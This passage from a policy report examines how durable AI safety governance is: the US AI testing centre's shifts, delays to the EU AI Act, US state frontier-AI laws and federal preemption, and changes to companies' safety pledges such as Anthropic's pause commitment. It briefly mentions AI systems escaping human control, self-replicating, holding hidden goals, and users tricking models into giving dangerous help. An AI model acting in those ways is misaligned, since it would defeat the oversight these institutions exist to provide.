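Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a more formal plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In about April, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

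Critics told the Associated Press that decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons could become political, and that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others thought being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official justified the change by saying that the Commerce Department had coordinated badly with the people making decisions about AI.

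The centre had little influence before, which strengthens the case for giving it more. Independence is of little use to an office if nobody has to consider its evidence, however good. In June the government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. But Transformer found that the tests had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

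Still, the critics can point to the pause in public reports, which Cairncross, one of the two officials to whom the staff would answer, helped order. The centre never had much legal independence to lose, since a commerce secretary could change its name and mission with a press statement. But it did have some distance from the White House, which made interference a little slower and easier to notice.

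The move would look like a gain if the staff found something the White House didn't want to hear and that finding changed a decision or reached Congress. But if the findings stay secret, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the staff influence decisions or just follow orders.

### Did the gain survive?

The gain survived in form. Neither renaming would count as a termination in Lewis's study of American agencies, because the centre stayed in NIST and kept much of its work.

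The centre tests models from more companies than it did in 2024, but it has lost part of its public reporting and has no permanent director. Its written mission is a poor guide to what it does. The 2025 list of example dangers left out AI systems that escape human control, yet by October 2026 NIST was publishing advice on that danger. Overall, the centre has been partly hollowed out and partly converted to other purposes, while its central activity, testing models, has grown.

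The evidence about CAISI's effect on developers is the least encouraging. Developers describe how they tested a new model in documents called system cards or model cards. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that the British institute had found, and none that CAISI had found. CAISI's staff may have reported weaknesses privately, so this doesn't prove that they changed nothing. But companies don't have to act on what CAISI finds, and there is little public evidence that any did.

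### Why the British institute grew

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its scope, much as the American change did four months later. But the institute kept working on the most serious dangers and has continued to publish. In July 2026 it released test results for two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, and announced that it would test a third.

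AISI's role is still widening. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains how the institute will help carry out a promise the prime minister made at the United Nations in September, to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely. AISI plans to work with companies to develop good practice that could later become formal standards. Like the American centre, it can't force developers to do anything, and it doesn't seek to impose requirements.

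A change of government can't by itself explain the difference between the British institute and the American centre, because Britain also changed government. The Conservatives founded the institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. Neither body has its own statute, so legal basis doesn't explain the difference either. Opposition from the AI industry also seems a poor explanation, since OpenAI has publicly asked for the American centre to get more money and support.

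Political sponsorship probably matters most. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation. In Washington, several offices more powerful than CAISI were competing to do similar work. People familiar with the matter told the *Wall Street Journal* that some officials believed the June order gave a new group a job that CAISI was already doing.

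Party politics made this worse. American Republicans inherited an office that came out of a Biden policy they had campaigned against, whereas in Britain both main parties could take credit for the institute. The difference may also be partly economic, because most of the frontier models the British institute tests belong to American or Chinese companies. A bad result therefore rarely embarrasses a British company, and testing gives Britain influence over a technology it mostly buys from abroad. In the US, by contrast, an official who publishes a bad result may hurt a company the president wants to succeed.

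The British case is also relevant to the argument about the White House, because it shows that an institute can work closely with a head of government and still publish. But an institute that depends on a prime minister's interest may suffer under a successor with other interests. British ministers have often closed agencies that earlier ministers created, so the institute's growth so far doesn't show that it would survive a hostile government.

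### The international network

The US government hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and under that name has published a list of good practices and open questions about measuring AI systems, according to NIST.

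The network has also dropped "safety" from its name, which may have helped it last. International bodies that do technical work have tended to outlive others, and an American government that distrusts talk of safety has less reason to leave a group that compares measurements. However, members may find it harder to agree on what to do when a measurement shows danger. CAISI's 2025 mission also included resisting burdensome foreign regulation, so the United States has a reason to keep the network from working on rules.

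Cooperation between the two largest participants is easier to check. The joint test of Kimi K3 took place six weeks after the reported pause, and in October the British institute still named CAISSI among its partners. Agreements between two institutes may therefore last better than the wider network, though these two institutes' governments also have an unusually close intelligence relationship.

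### Putting the American centre into law

Members of Congress tried to establish the institute in law before Trump returned to office. A House committee approved a bill to do so in September 2024, and FedScoop noted that the Senate had its own proposal, but neither became law.

A new attempt, the AI Security and Innovation Act, reached the House in June 2026. Its sponsor is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led a bipartisan task force on AI. He wanted to make the centre's work permanent, according to MeriTalk. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0. The bill would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call (2026).

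The wording of its purpose had changed since 2024. The earlier bill called for evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, as Tech Policy Press reported. The newer bill's title, as given in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), keeps almost the same sentence but refers only to evaluating AI systems. This may be a reasonable concession to win Republican votes. It also means a future director could switch to comparing American and Chinese models full-time and still be doing what Congress asked.

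Money is another limit. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*, the committee's Republican chairman supported amendments to raise the authorised amount and thought it should perhaps go higher still. But a House procedural rule capped it at $20 million, Transformer explains. That is twice the 2026 appropriation and roughly a quarter of the British budget. Congress must still appropriate the money each year and can choose to give less than the authorised amount.

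A larger proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it would also have the centre certify independent auditors, and that large developers would have to retain one. This would give the centre some power over companies. But the draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), and Democratic opposition to that provision has left the bill almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

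A statute would probably make the centre harder to abolish, as Lewis's results for other agencies suggest. It might also help the centre recruit, because specialists are more likely to leave a company for an office they expect to still exist in five years.

Since 2025 officials have kept the centre but removed a director, deleted a web page, paused reports and drawn staff towards the White House. A law that only establishes the centre and lists its tasks would probably not have prevented any of this. Protecting against such losses would require more specific clauses, such as a fixed term for the director, a deadline for publishing an unclassified summary of each test, and a duty to send the full results to Congress. Each of these has drawbacks. For instance, a fixed term would also protect a bad director, and a rigid publication rule could make companies less willing to share unreleased models.

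The June bill leaves open whether to move the centre out of NIST and what further authority and money it should have. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a study of both questions, though the phrase "If the Secretary conducts the study" seems to make even this optional. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or War Department, because the Commerce Department's main task is to promote economic growth.

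Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until an accident or a frightening new capability creates sudden interest in "beefing up CAISI". If he is right, keeping even a small centre open is very valuable, because assembling an experienced testing team takes longer than the few weeks Congress needs to double a budget.

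## AI statutes: postponed, amended, and threatened from above

Supporters of a permanent American testing centre want Congress to write it into law because they expect a statute to last longer than an order or a pledge. The AI laws of 2024 and 2025 are the field's first direct test of this view. California's law on frontier models took effect on time, but the EU postponed the largest group of duties in its law, and Colorado replaced its law before anyone had to obey it.

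### A ranking of speed and durability

*Between Niti and Nyaya*, published in November 2026, classifies protections in executive policy as quick to create but revocable, and those in statute as slow to create but durable. It makes an exception for governments' inventories of their own AI systems, which were created quickly and lasted from one administration to the next.

Most of the study is about North Carolina. The researchers interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, five before and four after it released an AI roadmap in July 2026. They also analysed 49 documents from 19 states. Language models suggested how to classify each passage, and people checked the results. In a random sample of 100 decisions, human coders agreed with the model on 97. For the main North Carolina documents, the researchers recorded whether each rule was binding and whether an affected person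 could invoke it.

The ranking, which takes up a few sentences near the end, rests on federal, European and Canadian cases outside the 49 documents. The documents couldn't have supported it, because 18 of the 19 states contribute only one report each, and a single report can't show how a state's rules changed over time.

The cases also fit the ranking poorly. The main example of a durable statute is the EU AI Act, which the EU has partly postponed. The example of a lasting executive rule is the federal inventory of AI uses, but Congress later wrote it into law, which may partly explain why it lasted. When the White House budget office replaced its 2024 memo on AI in 2025, it kept the requirements for appeals and human oversight but dropped those for notice and the right to opt out. All four requirements had the same legal form, so form can't explain why only two survived.

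A more useful idea in the study is "handoff". Many rules depend on a later document, such as a budget or a technical standard, and do little until somebody writes it. Whoever controls that document can therefore delay the rule without changing its text, which is roughly what happened in Europe.

### The EU postpones its largest duties

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as scoring people by their social behaviour, began on schedule on 2 February 2025, as did duties on the providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025.

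The largest group of duties was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep logs and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

In November 2025, less than nine months before these duties were due, the European Commission proposed to postpone them. It argued mainly that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. It also wanted to cut costs for European companies as part of a wider simplification of digital law. Because the Act is an EU regulation, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had to pass an amending regulation to change the date. That regulation moved the start for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, as *Between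 Niti and Nyaya* notes.

The argument about standards was reasonable, because the Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" and it is hard for a company to comply if nobody has agreed on what that means in practice. But the same argument will apply again in 2027 if the standards are still late. The Commission originally wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. That would have given companies, which help to write the standards, a reason to delay them. A fixed date at least removes this incentive.

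The duties on general-purpose models matter more for catastrophic risk, and they have fared better. All providers must document their models. Providers of the most capable models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Commission did not propose delaying any of these duties. However, under the original timetable, it could not fine these providers until August 2026, and models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. Although the duties started on time, providers therefore faced little penalty for ignoring them in the first year.

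Duties already in effect are also at risk. The same proposal would have weakened the requirement, in effect since February 2025, that companies make sure their staff understand the AI they use.

### Colorado replaces a law before it starts

Colorado's 2024 AI law addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Companies that built or used AI to help decide who got a job, a loan or a home would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most companies using these systems would have had to assess each one's effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations in May 2024 and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

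Colorado's legislators couldn't agree on how to change the state's AI law, so in a special session in August 2025 they moved its start to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Polis signed a replacement, effective 1 January 2027, based mainly on telling people when AI has been involved in a decision. It gives consumers rights to notice, correction and human review, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya*, but only the attorney general can enforce it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

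By then Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislators, but they don't fully explain the retreat. The governor had doubts about the law from the start, and the first delay came before President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

Nobody ever had to comply with the 2024 law, so it is impossible to know whether it would have worked or what it would have cost. Its supporters couldn't name anyone it had helped, and its opponents could cite any cost estimate because there were no actual costs to compare it with.

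### California and New York

California's SB 53 is the best evidence that laws last. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect only three months later.

California's SB 53 places its main duties on large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, compares the law with similar state laws. A large developer must publish a framework that covers how it handles catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft, and decides whether to use or release them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses and risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. California can fine a developer up to $1 million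 per violation.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $3 million for repeat violations. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a third such law, SB 315, which adds independent audits.

The California and New York laws lost their strictest parts before anyone had to obey them. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have barred developers from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 relied on disclosure instead, and legislators removed a plan for outside audits before passing it. In New York, the version the legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar ban on dangerous releases and fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut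 the largest fine by 90%, and brought the law close to SB 53.

The provisions that survived in both states mostly require developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report when something goes wrong. The leading developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so complying took little extra work. This fits the objection that only undemanding gains last. But the laws still make a difference, because a company can drop a voluntary framework at any time, and large developers in California are now required to have one.

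How much difference these laws make will depend on enforcement. California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but New York can't enforce its law until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether its staff follow it. Even governments often fail to carry out their own AI rules. *Between Niti and Nyaya* cites a review that looked for public records showing that agencies had carried out 45 federal AI requirements, and found them for fewer than 40%.

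### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's main AI bill never became law. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. A parliamentary committee was still working on it in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had the session of Parliament ended. All unfinished government bills lapsed, so the act failed without being voted down.

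In 2023 the government had asked companies to sign a voluntary code for generative AI, meant to apply until the Act took effect. When the bill lapsed, there was no longer a pending law to replace the code.

Canada still has a Treasury Board directive on how federal agencies use automated decisions. The executive can amend it at any time, which should make it weaker protection than a statute, but it has outlasted a bill that Parliament debated for two and a half years. For people choosing between an order now and a statute later, the risk that the statute never passes may be larger than the risk that somebody cancels the order.

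### Attempts to override state law

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law restricting AI models or automated decisions, without putting federal safety rules in their place. A compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Republicans tried to revive the idea that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

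On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

EPIC's president, Alan Butler, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order itself doesn't override any state law. It can only lead to lawsuits, in which a court would have to find that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. But the order can still affect states that never lose in court, because defending a law takes time and money, and a state may give up part of its AI law to protect its broadband grant.

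In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a draft statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to preempt state law. By then Colorado had replaced its law.

Meanwhile, the White House had asked Congress to act. Its March 2026 legislative framework described AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states should not regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The framework would still keep general state laws that protect children.

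On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious bipartisan proposal, a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws by making similar duties national. The draft would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks.

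Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft made no legal distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it, so the word "federalize" makes the proposal sound gentler than it is. State attorneys general could have enforced the national duties, but state legislators couldn't have strengthened them. The White House was also sceptical of strict duties on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

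The sponsors revised the draft and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause was narrower but no longer had an end date. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a separate bipartisan bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would also override state AI laws, though the senators had published no text.

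| Proposal | State laws it would override | When the override would end | What it would put in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Almost all laws that restrict AI | After ten years, later five | No safety rules |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate model development | After three years | Published frameworks, incident reports and licensed auditors for large developers |
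| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Never | Similar duties, with licensed auditors only for the very largest developers, and emergency orders |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, scope unpublished | Unpublished | A duty to design against catastrophic risks, and a power to block models |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal bill | Unpublished | A revised FRONTIER Act, full text unpublished |

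After the 99–1 vote, the main proposals in Congress offered more federal protection in exchange for preempting state laws. This suggests that the state laws already give their supporters some bargaining power, even if Congress eventually overrides them.

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Rijo (2026) argues in *Democrats win Congress* that this closes the Republican path to preemption for at least two years. Democrats still can't write the law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

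On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, will pass within the first few months of 2027. This may be too optimistic, because President Trump has spent a year trying to remove state rules, though Hashim thinks the scale of the defeat could change Trump's mind.

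### The case for one national rule

The industry's case is mainly about cost. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, while the frontier laws apply to only a handful of companies and closely resemble each other, so they can account for very little of the savings.

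A better argument for preemption rests on safety. A state can't easily hire experts in biological weapons or read classified intelligence, and a model that escapes its developer's control won't stay in one state. A federal law could also grant powers that the state laws do not. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office describes a power in the FRONTIER Act to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding, and the developer could challenge the order. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act contains the ban on dangerous releases that earlier versions had. Someone worried about catastrophe might reasonably accept preemption in return for a working power to stop a release.

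The same section would make this the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would replace the improvised pressure of June 2026 with a public procedure, written findings and reports to Congress. It would also leave officials with fewer options if the procedure proved too slow.

A clear disadvantage of a single rule is that it has no backup. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three similar state laws has a 20% chance of disappearing within five years and a federal law has a 10% chance. If the state laws disappear independently, the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The federal law would be safer than any one state law, but the public would be about twelve times as likely to end up with no law at all. In practice the states aren't fully independent, since Congress could override all three laws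 at once or the same companies could lobby in each capital. That raises the chance of losing all three above 0.8%, but unless the federal government intervened, three separate legislatures would still have to act.

Floor preemption would set a national minimum and let states go further. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which law is more protective. New York requires an incident report within 72 hours, while the June draft allowed 15 days but added licensed auditors. Each is stricter on one point, so companies would probably take the question to court. The industry may also see little benefit in a federal floor if it still has to comply with the strictest state's law.

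### Why preemption could be hard to undo

A preemption statute would be as hard to repeal as any other federal statute, and the companies that gained from it would lobby to keep it. The longer it lasted, the fewer people the states would have with experience running their own rules.

Preemption may also outlast the safety duties that come with it. Auditors, testing staff and a new official at the Commerce Department all need money and political support. A ban on state laws needs neither, because a company can raise it as a defence in court. A hostile administration could therefore make the federal duties ineffective and leave the states unable to replace them. The FRONTIER Act includes a real safeguard, since state attorneys general who opted in could enforce the main duties themselves, but they would still depend on a federal official to license auditors and write the detailed rules.

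The FRONTIER Act could leave a gap in oversight from the day it takes effect. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the act would preempt state laws immediately, although the market for licensed auditors would take years to set up. One solution would be to let each state duty lapse only when its federal replacement is working.

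This gap could widen over time. According to the July summary, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending above which a developer is covered, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If dangerous models began to fall below the thresholds, Congress would have to act to bring them under the federal rules, and states might be barred from covering them in the meantime.

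Under the June draft, preemption would have ended after three years unless Congress voted to renew it, so deadlock would have favored its opponents. The July bill has no end date, so opponents would have to pass a new law to end preemption. In June, Trahan's office defended the end date as a way to force Congress to stay engaged with the issue.

But a ban with an end date can still become permanent. In 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states for three years from introducing new taxes on internet access. Congress renewed the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. By then the internet industry was much larger, and a vote to let the ban end would have looked like a vote for a new tax. AI companies could make a similar argument in three years, when more of the economy will depend on their products.

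### Between passage and entry into force

Six sets of duties show how much can happen after a law passes and before it applies.

| Duties | Wait between becoming law and original start date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 3 months | Started on time |
| EU bans on certain practices | 6 months | Started on time |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 12 months | Started on time |
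| New York's RAISE Act | 12 months | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2024 law | 20 months | Postponed, then replaced |
| EU duties on stand-alone high-risk systems | 24 months | Postponed by 16 months |

All three sets of duties that have reached their start date after a wait of a year or less began on time, but both sets with a longer wait did not. This fits Levin and colleagues' warning that governments accept distant burdens and then annul them as the date approaches. Colorado acted just over five months before its first deadline and less than seven weeks before its second.

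This may be partly a matter of time. Even if the monthly risk never changed, a law with a two-year wait would give its opponents eight times as long as one with a three-month wait. But the monthly risk is probably also higher before a law takes effect. A company that wins a delay before then saves the whole cost of compliance. Afterwards, it has already hired the staff and written the documents, so it has less to gain, and the law may have produced benefits that people would miss.

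Another explanation is that legislators allow more time for duties that are hard to meet, and hard duties attract more opposition. The two postponed laws applied to employers, banks and many other businesses, while SB 53 and the EU's duties on general-purpose models mainly required a few developers to do things that several were already doing. A shorter wait might have let the high-risk duties take effect as planned, or it might have led to an earlier fight and the same result. With so few cases, three of them from one EU law, it is hard to separate the effect of the wait from that of the burden.

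So far, duties seem to be most at risk before they apply, at least when they are demanding. That may change, because Ragusa found that the risk of repeal for major American laws rises for about ten years after enactment, and none of these laws is three years old. SB 53 is in force but remains a target of federal preemption. It is still better placed than Colorado's original law, because Congress has used it as a model for national duties, which could preserve much of what it does if California can no longer enforce it.

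A drafter who wants a demanding duty to last could start the easy parts within months and give the hard parts a fixed date that doesn't depend on unfinished standards. Companies would then have teams and reports in place before the expensive duties begin. The EU staged its duties this way, but it put general-purpose models and high-risk systems on separate tracks, so most of the companies that complied in 2025 did not face the larger burden in 2026. New York's law and Colorado's replacement are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties face a harder test in the autumn of 2027, when European companies will know whether the standards are ready and will still have a few months to ask for another delay.

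## Company pledges: audits of compliance and comparisons of successive versions

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework but mostly lets them decide what goes into it, so a company can still remove a promise it finds too burdensome. Researchers can check such promises by scoring what companies did against what they had promised, or by comparing successive versions of the same document. Scoring has mostly shown how vague many of the promises are. Comparing versions gives a clearer result, showing that in February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind, which it had never had to carry out. That was probably the most demanding promise any leading developer had made.

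### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-made images and sound, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. They said they would keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order did not cancel the promises.

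Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the promises' own wording. On model weights, for example, they checked whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats and whether it limited access to staff who needed it. A company earned a point only if documents it had published itself by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

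The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also print an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits their scores for individual companies.) They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and eight scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and both earned that point for their testing agreements with the American AI Safety Institute.

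A score of zero may mean that a company broke its promise, or only that it published nothing on the subject. The companies had promised public reporting on just one of the eight subjects, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft in detail. Secrecy is a weak justification for the zeros on rewards, though, because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it.

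High scores can also be misleading. The average for labelling images and sound was 92%, largely because half of the companies make no models that produce either and so got full marks automatically. Without the four labelling indicators, a company of this kind that scored 37% (11 points out of 30) would score 27% (7 out of 26). Other promises were so vague that almost any effort earned credit. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

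The audit is weak evidence of whether the practices last, because it stops three weeks before Trump took office. It also can't show what the companies would have done without the promises. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices fitted the promises better. Scoring the same 30 indicators again now would at least show which practices have disappeared since 2024. The scorers would need to look for promises that companies stopped reporting on as well as ones they failed to keep, because many corporate climate targets vanished without a final result.

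### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that level.

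In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore missed the deadline. But this count shows only that the documents exist. Since each company sets its own thresholds, it can keep the Seoul promise by choosing a threshold it doesn't expect to reach, or by moving one it is about to reach. Someone has to read the frameworks as they change to notice this.

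### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case to study because the company has published every version with notes on what changed. The policy also predates the Seoul commitments and partly inspired them.

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Its best model at the time, Claude 2, was ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Before training such a model, Anthropic would need security strong enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal it. Anthropic could release the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

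Anthropic would test each model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better training methods) and every three months. It would design the tests to give a warning before the model reached the danger level, with a safety margin of about six times the effective compute. If a model triggered a warning and the next level's security measures weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock away the weights and decide whether to delete them.

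Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It stated in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. The policy allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

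### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

The second version, in October 2024, kept the pause but relaxed many of the requirements around it. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four small lapses from the first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Staff had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin.

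Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible, and few companies would have published them. But it mostly responded by changing the rules. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, clarified the ambiguous wording about tasks, and removed the fixed margin. The missing techniques were the only lapse it promised to track and avoid in future. Under a footnote in the new version, Anthropic might also lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, which directly contradicted the 2023 footnote.

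In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one. It said that dangerous capabilities don't fall into clear groups, so it would instead review its whole list of thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (14 May 2025) removed "sophisticated" insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. These were people who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that most of the biological danger came from users tricking a public model, which doesn't require theft. This is a reasonable argument about biological weapons, but the change meant that the standard no longer had to stop the people best placed to steal the weights.

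Anthropic's policy still included the pause in May 2025. If the company couldn't meet the ASL-3 standard even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, and it would not train an equally capable model until the security was in place.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The duty to keep risks acceptably low is now one of the recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic writes of all these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

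The difference is clearest for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In 2025 Anthropic required, at a minimum, security that could stop a state from stealing such a model's weights. In version 3.0 it recommends roughly that level of security to the industry, while Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep complete records of its AI development, examine its models for hidden goals, and report the results. It also promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections or better ones, so the safeguards it had already built are still required.

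| Clause | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards fall behind | Yes, for training and release | Yes, with withdrawal or deletion of the model as a last resort | Only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards |
| Planning for a pause | Finances arranged to allow one | Internal procedures and exercises | No promise to plan for one |
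| Tests for the next danger level | Defined before reaching the current level | Promise dropped in March 2025 | No fixed levels; Anthropic argues each case |
| Rivals' unsafe models | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | A possible reason to lower safeguards | A reason not to promise a pause |
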